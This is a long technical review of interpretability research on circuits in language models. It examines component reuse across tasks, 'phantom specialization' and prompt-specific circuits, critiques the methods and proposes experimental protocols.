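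This causes a problem for the necessity scores too. By Li and Subramani's counts, every EAP-IG component circuit of this size contains more than half of its model's MLP blocks, and for addition in the Llama models it contains all 28. The rest of the model therefore has too few blocks for the control they describe. If the control they actually used had fewer MLP blocks than the circuit, it would have done less damage, and the figure of 0.56 would be too high. This problem doesn't affect the specificity gap, which doesn't use the control.

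Each circuit may consist of general machinery plus a smaller part specific to the task. An experiment tested this on pairs of tasks by separately ablating the components found in both circuits and those found in only one. A component counted as part of a circuit only if it appeared in every example, which is a strict definition. On every task except addition, removing the shared components did the most damage. Removing the components exclusive to one task generally harmed the other tasks about as much as that task, or more. When addition's exclusive components were removed, however, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%.

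In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads, in layer 15, directs much of its attention to the digits in addition, to the truth values in logic and to the names in the task about people. Its role looks much more general across these tasks than in addition alone, where a researcher could easily call it a digit head and make it part of an arithmetic circuit.

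### How much depends on the method

The two attribution methods often identify different components as important. Their circuits for the same task have an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks average 0.56. You could therefore predict a circuit's components better from the method than from the task.

The same model and prompts can produce different depth profiles, depending on how researchers score the units and how many they keep. EAP-IG strongly favours MLP blocks and selects more components from early layers than RelP does. Under EAP-IG, circuits made from the top 1% of components also tend to lie earlier in the model than larger ones. A band of layers that stands out under only one method may therefore reflect how that method scores units.

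### Features, and a circuit the model didn't need

In an appendix, Li and Subramani repeated the tests on Gemma-2-2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which are closer to the units used in the analogy study. The features behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while reuse for components was at least 91% on every task. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

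Most of the difference in reuse came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. On logic and the science questions, only 2–5% of an example's feature circuit was in the consensus set. Increasing the dictionary size from about 16,000 to about 65,000 features per layer made little difference on the three tasks they checked. They didn't try transcoders, whose features stand in for MLP blocks and might behave differently.

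The task about people is the most relevant to the argument from recurrence. A typical prompt is "Mary and John met before John gave the book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Removing all 256 features that appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples left accuracy at 100%. But removing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the template, while the features that determine the name differ from example to example.

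The first half of the experiment is direct evidence that recurring features are not the core of the reasoning, since the model did the task perfectly without them. The second half is weaker evidence because each example's own set had at least four times as many features as the shared set, so removing it would probably do more damage anyway. A fair comparison would remove 256 features and measure the log-probability in both cases.

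The idea that the shared features encode the template also needs testing. The corrupted prompts use the same template with the names swapped, and a feature that is equally active on both versions scores zero. The shared features must therefore respond at least slightly to which name appears where.

### When the prompts call on other skills

A set of prompts usually requires other skills besides the one that defines it. If some texts in a dataset for copying patterns also involve arithmetic, the resulting circuit may include units for arithmetic. A test of faithfulness won't reveal the problem, because those units help the model reproduce its output. Similarly, the consensus set for multiple-choice medical questions may contain whatever the model uses to match an answer to its letter, which is unrelated to medicine.

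In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to remove such confounds from circuits in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They represent a circuit as a collection of paths, or chains of connected components, and divide the paths into those for the target skill, those for other skills the text requires, and those that predict the next token from the last token alone (self effects). Through a self effect, for example, the model might continue "Francis" with "Bacon" whatever came before.

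To separate them, they rewrote each text in two ways. One version removed the target skill and the other kept only the last token's influence. They then counted how often a path was in the circuit for the original text but in neither of the other two:

$$\text{effect}(\text{path}) = \frac{N(\text{in original, not in background, not in self})}{N_{\text{all}}}$$

Paths above a chosen threshold make up the skill. An earlier version of the work, *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), estimates that about 10–20% of the paths common in the rewritten texts belonged to none of the skills under study. These paths probably came from other skills that the study didn't control for.

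After this filtering, the skills seem to build on each other. About 74% of the connections for induction (the copying that induction heads do) also belonged to the simpler skill of reading the previous token, compared with 19% under ordinary circuit discovery. Chen and colleagues also report that simple skills are in earlier layers, with previous-token reading in layers 0–2 and induction in layers 0–6. However, their list of key components for both skills also includes two in the last layer.

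Their ablation results don't show that the paths are specific to individual skills. They removed each skill's paths in turn and measured how often the model still gave its original output. Removing 500 random paths left 18–30% of the outputs unchanged. Removing any one skill's paths left at most 8% unchanged, whichever skill the text required. Without the paths for induction, for instance, the model also failed on every text that required only the previous token.

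This is evidence that the paths are necessary, but the damage table resembles the first invented one, with nearly every number at the limit. The hierarchy of skills could explain this, since the paths for a complex skill include many of the paths for simpler ones. A test would be to remove only the paths that the complex skill doesn't share with the simpler skills and check whether the simpler skills still work. The figures also need confirmation, because the 2024 version reports exactly the same ablation results with a different pruning procedure.

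### Separating the task from its wording

Li and Subramani's six tasks differ in wording, subject and type of answer as well as in the reasoning they require. A set of neurons needed only for addition could therefore be specific to arithmetic, to prompts full of digits or to numerical answers. To find out which, researchers have to vary these factors one at a time.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, do this with ten tasks and five models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each model calculates "2 * 1 + 3" in one task and "two times one plus three" in another, which changes the wording but not the calculation. In other tasks, it only converts the same expressions from numerals to words or back. They also compare finding the first operation in an expression with finding the head word of the lowest phrase in a sentence, because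 both require working out a structure.

Their circuits consist of connections between components, and they test whether one task's circuit can do another task. For a prompt $x$ from task $A$ and its corrupted version $\tilde{x}$, the score is

$$F(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \frac{m_{A \leftarrow B}(x) - m(\tilde{x})}{m(x) - m(\tilde{x})}$$

Here $m_{A \leftarrow B}(x)$ is the result when the connections in $B$'s circuit keep their normal activations on $x$ and all other connections take their activations from $\tilde{x}$. A score near 1 means $B$'s circuit is enough to do task $A$. Only the choice of connections comes from $B$, and all the activations come from prompts for $A$.

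The two calculation circuits were similar even though one task used numerals and the other words. Circuits for calculating expressions were less similar to circuits for converting the same expressions. Arithmetic and language circuits mostly couldn't do each other's tasks, and neither could the two structure-finding circuits. The broad division between arithmetic and language also appeared with larger circuits and with circuits just large enough to do their own task.

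The contrast between calculating and converting is weaker than it looks because the main experiments score only the first token of the answer. When the conversion task's answer is "two times one plus three", the first token is "two", so the model only has to convert one number, whereas calculation requires the whole expression. The tasks therefore differ in difficulty and in how much of the prompt matters, as well as in whether they require arithmetic.

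These results and Li and Subramani's finding that components are hardly specific at all can both be true, because two tasks can use the same MLP blocks through different connections. The tests also measure different things. Removing a block that both tasks need will damage both, but that block can't do either task without the rest of the circuit. Kisako and colleagues warn that very low overlap doesn't prove that circuits are independent, because a few important connections may serve several tasks.

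### A protocol for a category circuit

Suppose researchers want to know whether Gemma-2-2B has a circuit for analogies. They could cross the category with the wording and the type of answer:

| Category | Wording | Answer is a country | Answer is a workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | "is to" | Paris is to France as Berlin is to | Doctor is to hospital as teacher is to |
| Analogy | colons | Paris:France::Berlin: | doctor:hospital::teacher: |
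| Copying | "is to" | Paris is to France as Paris is to | Doctor is to hospital as doctor is to |
| Copying | colons | Paris:France::Paris: | doctor:hospital::doctor: |

The copying prompts look like analogies, but the model can answer them by repeating a word. A third category, plain recall, with prompts such as "Berlin is the capital of", would show whether the analogy prompts require more than recalling the fact. Each cell needs many prompts with different entities, and the model has to do well on all of them before anyone removes any part of it.

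The researchers would then find the consensus set on some of the prompts and test it on others. They should find it on the "is to" analogies and test it on the colon analogies with new entities, then do the reverse, because a random split would put the same wording in both halves. Early features may fail this test because they respond to particular words. That would be a finding about the early layers, so the evaluation should include them. The researchers should also choose the attribution method, the pruning threshold and the required share of prompts before looking at the test results, and repeat the analysis with a second attribution method.

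For the ablation, each control set needs as many features in each layer as the circuit has, and they need to be about as active. Most features in a dictionary are inactive on any given prompt, so removing 180 random ones might have no effect. With 99 matched control sets, the circuit would have only a 1% chance of doing more damage than all of them if it were just another random set.

If removing the circuit completely reduces accuracy to zero in every category, the researchers can scale its features down gradually until analogies lose about half their accuracy, then measure accuracy in the other categories at the same setting. They should report each loss as a share of the accuracy above chance.

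The completed damage table can then support or rule out several explanations:

- If all the analogy prompts suffer and the copying and recall prompts mostly don't, the circuit is a good candidate for analogies.
- If every prompt with the "is to" wording suffers, including copying, the circuit belongs to the template.
- If only the prompts about countries suffer, it belongs to the subject.
- If recall suffers as much as analogies, the circuit probably retrieves the fact rather than transferring the relation.

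The last test is transfer. The researchers keep only the circuit they found with countries and check whether the model can still complete analogies about workplaces. They can also move activations between prompts, as in the entity swaps. If the circuit carries the relation, copying its activations from a prompt about capitals into one about currencies should change the answer from a currency to a capital. A circuit that only supplies something else analogies need, such as attention to the right words, can pass the ablation tests and fail this one.

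### Predicting the errors

All of these tests treat the circuit as a whole. The staged reading also says what each band of layers does, so it should predict how the model will fail without the circuit's features in that band:

| Band | Supposed job | Predicted error | Possible output for "Paris is to France as Berlin is to" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | syntax | broken form | "to", or nothing |
| Middle | knowledge of the subject | fluent, but from the wrong domain | "school" |
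| Late | answer selection | a wrong option of the right kind | "Austria" |

One can measure this with the model's probabilities instead of only its top answer. Before the experiment, the researchers list the tokens that would continue the sentence grammatically and, among these, the ones that name countries. The probability of the right answer is then a product of three factors:

$$p(\text{Germany}) = p(\text{form}) \times p(\text{country} \mid \text{form}) \times p(\text{Germany} \mid \text{country})$$

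Here are some invented results that would fit the staged reading:

| Features removed | Right form | Country, given right form | Germany, given a country | Probability of "Germany" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Early | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Middle | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Late | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Accuracy alone would not distinguish the three bands, but the three factors show what each band affects. If later stages depend on earlier ones, removing the early features can reduce all three factors, so almost any result would be consistent with the prediction for the early band. The prediction for the late band is easier to disprove, because removing features that only select the answer should leave the form and the domain nearly intact.

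The early prediction is also too easy to confirm, because damage to the first layers often produces nonsense whichever features researchers remove. The result supports the prediction only if removing the circuit's early features breaks the form more than removing matched random features from the same layers does. The late band needs the same comparison, because random damage there may have its own typical errors.

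Missing knowledge can also produce a wrong answer of the right kind. In Lindsey and colleagues' Dallas experiment, the model still named state capitals without its features for the city. Researchers therefore need to separate knowledge about the domain (the answer is a country) from knowledge about the entity (Berlin is in Germany), and predict a different error when each is missing. If they get "Austria" after removing either the middle band or the late one, they can't tell from the errors which band selects the answer.

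Alagbe and colleagues' results show why researchers have to make their predictions before seeing the outputs. Suppressing the same four features produced "France", "be" or "fish", depending on the prompt. By the table of predictions, "France" is a selection error and "be" is broken form, while "fish" is harder to classify because it repeats a word from the prompt. Someone who had already seen the outputs could find a way to attribute all three to the same band. To prevent this, the researchers should write down the categories of error in advance and have people who don't know which features were suppressed sort the outputs.

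## One mechanism or several within a category

Researchers usually find a category's circuit by averaging over its prompts or by keeping the units that recur across the prompts' circuits. If the model handles half of the prompts in one way and half in another, the result is a mixture that doesn't describe how it handles any of them. Comparing circuits prompt by prompt can reveal the split, but whether two circuits have the same parts doesn't establish whether they compute the same thing.

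### Finding the recipient

Much of the evidence comes from indirect object identification (IOI), the task in Li and Subramani's tests in which the model has to name the person who receives something. In an example from *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small gets roughly 80% of such prompts right. The task is convenient because its answer is a single token and researchers can vary the names, objects and wording separately.

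*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) summarises the standard account of the circuit in three steps:

1. Some attention heads detect that one name, here John, occurs twice.
2. Inhibition heads respond by writing a signal about the repeated name into the residual stream.
3. The signal keeps the mover heads from attending to that name, so they attend to the other one and copy it to the output.

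The paper also concludes that part of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit is a general procedure for copying from a list of options. In GPT-2 Medium, the IOI circuit shares about 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, so a large overlap between two prompts is weak evidence that they belong to the same category.

### Tracing one prompt at a time

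The three-step account describes IOI prompts in general. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt to see whether the account misses differences between them. Their method explains why a head attends where it does, which attribution graphs with frozen attention can't do.

Before normalisation, a head's attention from position $d$ to position $s$ depends on a score that one can split into separate channels:

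$$A'_{ds} = x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two positions, and $\Omega$ is a matrix from the head's weights. Each channel $k$ pairs a direction $u_k$ at the attending position with a direction $v_k$ at the other, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pairing. A signal is the part of one earlier component's output that lies along one of these directions. The method removes the most influential signals one by one until the head no longer attends to the other position. It then repeats this for the heads that produced those signals, working back through the model. It can't trace what caused an MLP block to produce a signal.

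The prompts came in 15 wordings and two name orders, and the researchers kept only those the model answered correctly. They grouped the circuits by the Jaccard distance between their sets of signals. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two families, one for each name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller families that followed the wording. Circuits in Gemma-2-2B also varied with the template. So the property that divides a category's prompts in one model may be irrelevant in another.

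The two families in GPT-2 small both use head 9 in layer 9, a mover head, but it receives different signals:

| Order of names | Example | Recipient | What the signals seem to represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient first | While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to | Justin | general cues about parallel or repeated structure |
| Recipient second | Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to | Kelly | "second item in a parallel pair" |

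In the second example, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item, and another head writes a matching signal at the final "to". This method can't work when the recipient comes first. A circuit averaged over both orders would contain the mover head and both sets of signals, even though each prompt mainly relies on one set.

The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the families. A language model wrote the descriptions from example texts, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2-2B passed a test of whether the description fits those texts better than random ones. One could test the "second item" account by copying the signals from a Kelly prompt into a Justin prompt. If the account is right, the head should attend more to Daniel, the second name, and the model should become more likely to give the wrong answer.

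### The same heads in several languages

Franco and colleagues also translated the prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model reused many components in all four languages. But when the researchers compared signals as well as components, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so reversing the two names changed the circuit more than translating the prompt did.

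Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others. Across the six pairs of languages, the distance between circuits correlated with differences in syntax (0.83) and with how distantly the languages are related (0.88). Gemma-2-2B gave similar figures. Six pairs from four languages are very little data, and Franco and colleagues call this result suggestive.

Language-specific signals are compatible with the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares across languages in its middle layers. The two findings come from different models and concern different units, and the Jaccard distance treats two signals as unrelated if they use different channels, even if both mean "the other name". Still, the result shows that a list of shared heads can make the computation look more uniform than it is.

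Sometimes the shared parts behave the same way. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that give examples of a task, such as naming capitals, with prompts that give instructions for it. On average, the two types shared 73% of what the paper calls lexical task heads. These heads also produced the same outputs for both types, which is better evidence of a common mechanism than the overlap alone.

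### Different circuits for one copying rule

Differences between circuits can be misleading too. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task and template the same and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model had to copy the target, which had followed those five words the first time.

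The words came from one of four frequency bands, or from a control mixture of all four. The researchers extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total. They used ACDC, an algorithm that goes through a model's connections, replaces each one's value with its value from a corrupted prompt, and removes the connection if the output barely changes.

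The circuits looked specialised. Two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, and in the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were bigger. To find out whether the differences mattered, the researchers took the connections found in all five conditions as a strict core. They then added the connections found in only one band and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others:

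| Model size | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Circuit accuracy kept by the strict core | Benefit to other bands, as a share of benefit to own band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% | 97% |

Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped nearly as much with common ones. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, where circuits differ in structure but there's no reliable evidence of a matching difference in what they compute. They attribute the structural differences to several redundant routes in the model, with small differences in the data determining which ones the algorithm keeps. In the 1.4B model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band, yet circuits from one sample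 of a band worked about equally well on the band's other samples.

The strict core does badly for the same reason. If the model has several usable routes, the algorithm may keep a different one each time, so none of them will be in every circuit. When the researchers kept connections found in at least three of the five conditions, they closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit in every model above 70M. Someone who looked only at the strict core of the 1.4B model might conclude that the bands have little in common.

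The full circuits are not quite interchangeable. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which include most of the connections in the others. That seems plausible, since the asymmetry mostly reversed on subject–verb agreement, a second task in which rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger.

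To check that the test could have found specialization, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. The first token determined whether a model had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorized pairing. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The test can therefore detect a large difference in mechanism, although it might miss subtler ones.

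A circuit's accuracy also depends on whether researchers keep single connections or whole components. When they kept every outgoing connection from any component in the strict core, the core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, with the largest rise in the 1.4B model. A list of components can therefore seem to explain a behaviour even when the circuit lacks most of the necessary connections.

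### Interchange interventions

The transfer tests compare extracted circuits. Makou and colleagues also tested the full models with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that asks whether a state from one prompt can do the same job in another:

1. Take two prompts with different target words, such as one made of rare words and one made of common words.
2. Run the model on the rare-word prompt and record the residual stream at the last position, after a chosen layer.
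3. Run it on the common-word prompt, but replace the residual stream at the same place with the recorded one.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check whether the model outputs the target from the rare-word prompt.
5. Repeat with many pairs, including pairs from the same band. If the model handles the bands differently, swaps between bands should fail more often than swaps within one.

At the best layer, swaps between bands succeeded at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. The success rates within and between bands differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. In layers 0 to 2, the swap never transferred the target.

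This is weaker evidence for a common mechanism than it seems, because the best layers were late. They were layer 11 of 12 in the 160M model and layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model, which are the last layers if numbering starts at 0. By then, the state at the last position probably contains the answer, so the swap mostly shows that the model outputs rare and common words in the same way and is little evidence of how it found them. A stricter test would compare swaps within and between bands at earlier layers, where the success rate starts to rise. The transfer tests are better evidence that the copying itself is the same.

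The only real effect of word frequency was on how late the model's intermediate predictions settled on the final answer. They settled 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61–72% for common ones, with the largest difference in the 1.4B model. Two sets of prompts can therefore have different depth profiles even if the model uses the same mechanism for both.

### When the wording changes

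Some differences between circuits may still be real despite these results. Makou and colleagues changed only the words, while Franco and colleagues changed the structure of the sentence, which could cause the model to work differently.

Research on subject–verb agreement suggests a shared mechanism in one case and separate mechanisms in another. In the Pythia models, circuits transferred well between rare and common subjects, and the connections found in at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the accuracy. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) varied the template, using 1,000 samples in GPT-2 small. The circuits formed two groups, with substantial overlap within each and almost none between them. The paper concludes that different templates trigger different circuits. That may well be right, but low overlap can't establish it without a functional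 test.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether the circuit for one variant of a task reproduces the model's behaviour on another variant. It did so in fewer than half of the pairs of variants. Some tasks therefore seem to involve several mechanisms, which a single circuit for the whole task would mix together.

Overlap was a poor guide to which circuits would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for circuit pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

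### Circuit stability

A different approach is to measure how much a model's circuit changes across a category and ask whether the changes predict its mistakes. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, does this without deciding which connections are in the circuit. He gives every connection $e$ a score for how much the model's performance changes without it:

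$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big]$$

where $M$ is the model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with connection $e$ ablated, and $L$ measures performance on input $x$ with correct output $y$. He calls the full set of scores a soft circuit.

One then divides the task into subtasks and compares their soft circuits with a similarity measure $K$. Sun uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two subtasks rank all the connections in the same order and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. A model is $\varepsilon$-circuit stable if

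$$\inf_{S \in \mathscr{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\big[K(c_s, c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon$$

The average similarity between subtasks must exceed $\varepsilon$ for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers (the collection $\mathscr{P}$). A model could be stable when the researcher divides addition problems by whether they require carrying, but unstable when the researcher divides them by length.

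Sun's main case study is addition in Gemma-2-2B. He created 64 subtasks by varying the number of digits in each number from one to eight. With a similarity threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families, including one where the numbers have equal length, one where the first is longer and one where the second is longer. The model was also more accurate when the longer number came first, and in some cases reversing the order changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

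The number of families depends on the threshold, so finding five doesn't show that Gemma-2-2B has five ways to add. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks belong to one family, and as the threshold approaches 1, each becomes its own family. The scores also depend on performance, so a subtask the model often fails could have a different soft circuit because of those failures. The link between circuits and accuracy is therefore a correlation, and causation could run in either direction.

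Sun acknowledges that two different soft circuits can carry out the same algorithm. He considers this a strength of the measure because a model with fewer duplicate mechanisms should generalize better. This could be a reasonable choice for predicting mistakes, but it leaves open the possibility of phantom specialization when the measure is used to decide whether a category has one mechanism.

### Checking each family of prompts

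Neither overlap nor difference between circuits can settle whether two groups of prompts share a mechanism, and each finding needs its own functional test. If the circuits differ, researchers should run the model with only one group's circuit intact and check whether it still handles the other group's prompts. They should also extract several circuits from the same group to measure how much of the difference comes from extraction alone.

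If the circuits overlap, a transfer test may not be enough to show that the groups share one mechanism. The test uses activations from the prompt the model is answering, so a shared head can pass even if it receives different signals in each group. Researchers need to swap the signals between groups, at a layer where the model hasn't yet computed the answer.

Depth profiles need the same care, because pooling can make two alternative mechanisms look like two stages of one. Suppose a category has 20 prompts in two families of ten, and the model handles each family differently:

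| Layer | Shared within family A | Shared within family B | Pooled, in at least 50% of prompts | Pooled, in at least 80% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 (the same features) | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 14 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

At the 50% threshold, the pooled profile suggests a circuit that starts at layer 0, continues at layer 6 and finishes at layer 14, but no prompt uses both the layer 6 and layer 14 groups of features. At the 80% threshold, both of those groups disappear, and the category seems to have only an early circuit.

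This could easily affect a small study. Three of Alagbe and colleagues' five analogies are about capitals, so a feature that the model uses only for capitals would still count among the 510 features found in at least three graphs.

To check for this, researchers can group the prompts by the similarity of their graphs, or by known properties such as word order, and compute a profile for each group. Clustering methods can produce groups even from noise, so the groups should also predict the circuits of new prompts. If the peaks are in the same layers in every group, the pooled profile is a fair summary of where the shared features are. If the peaks are in different layers, the groups may use different mechanisms, or the model may just take more layers to reach the answer for some prompts, as it did with rare words. A transfer test between the groups can help distinguish these two explanations.
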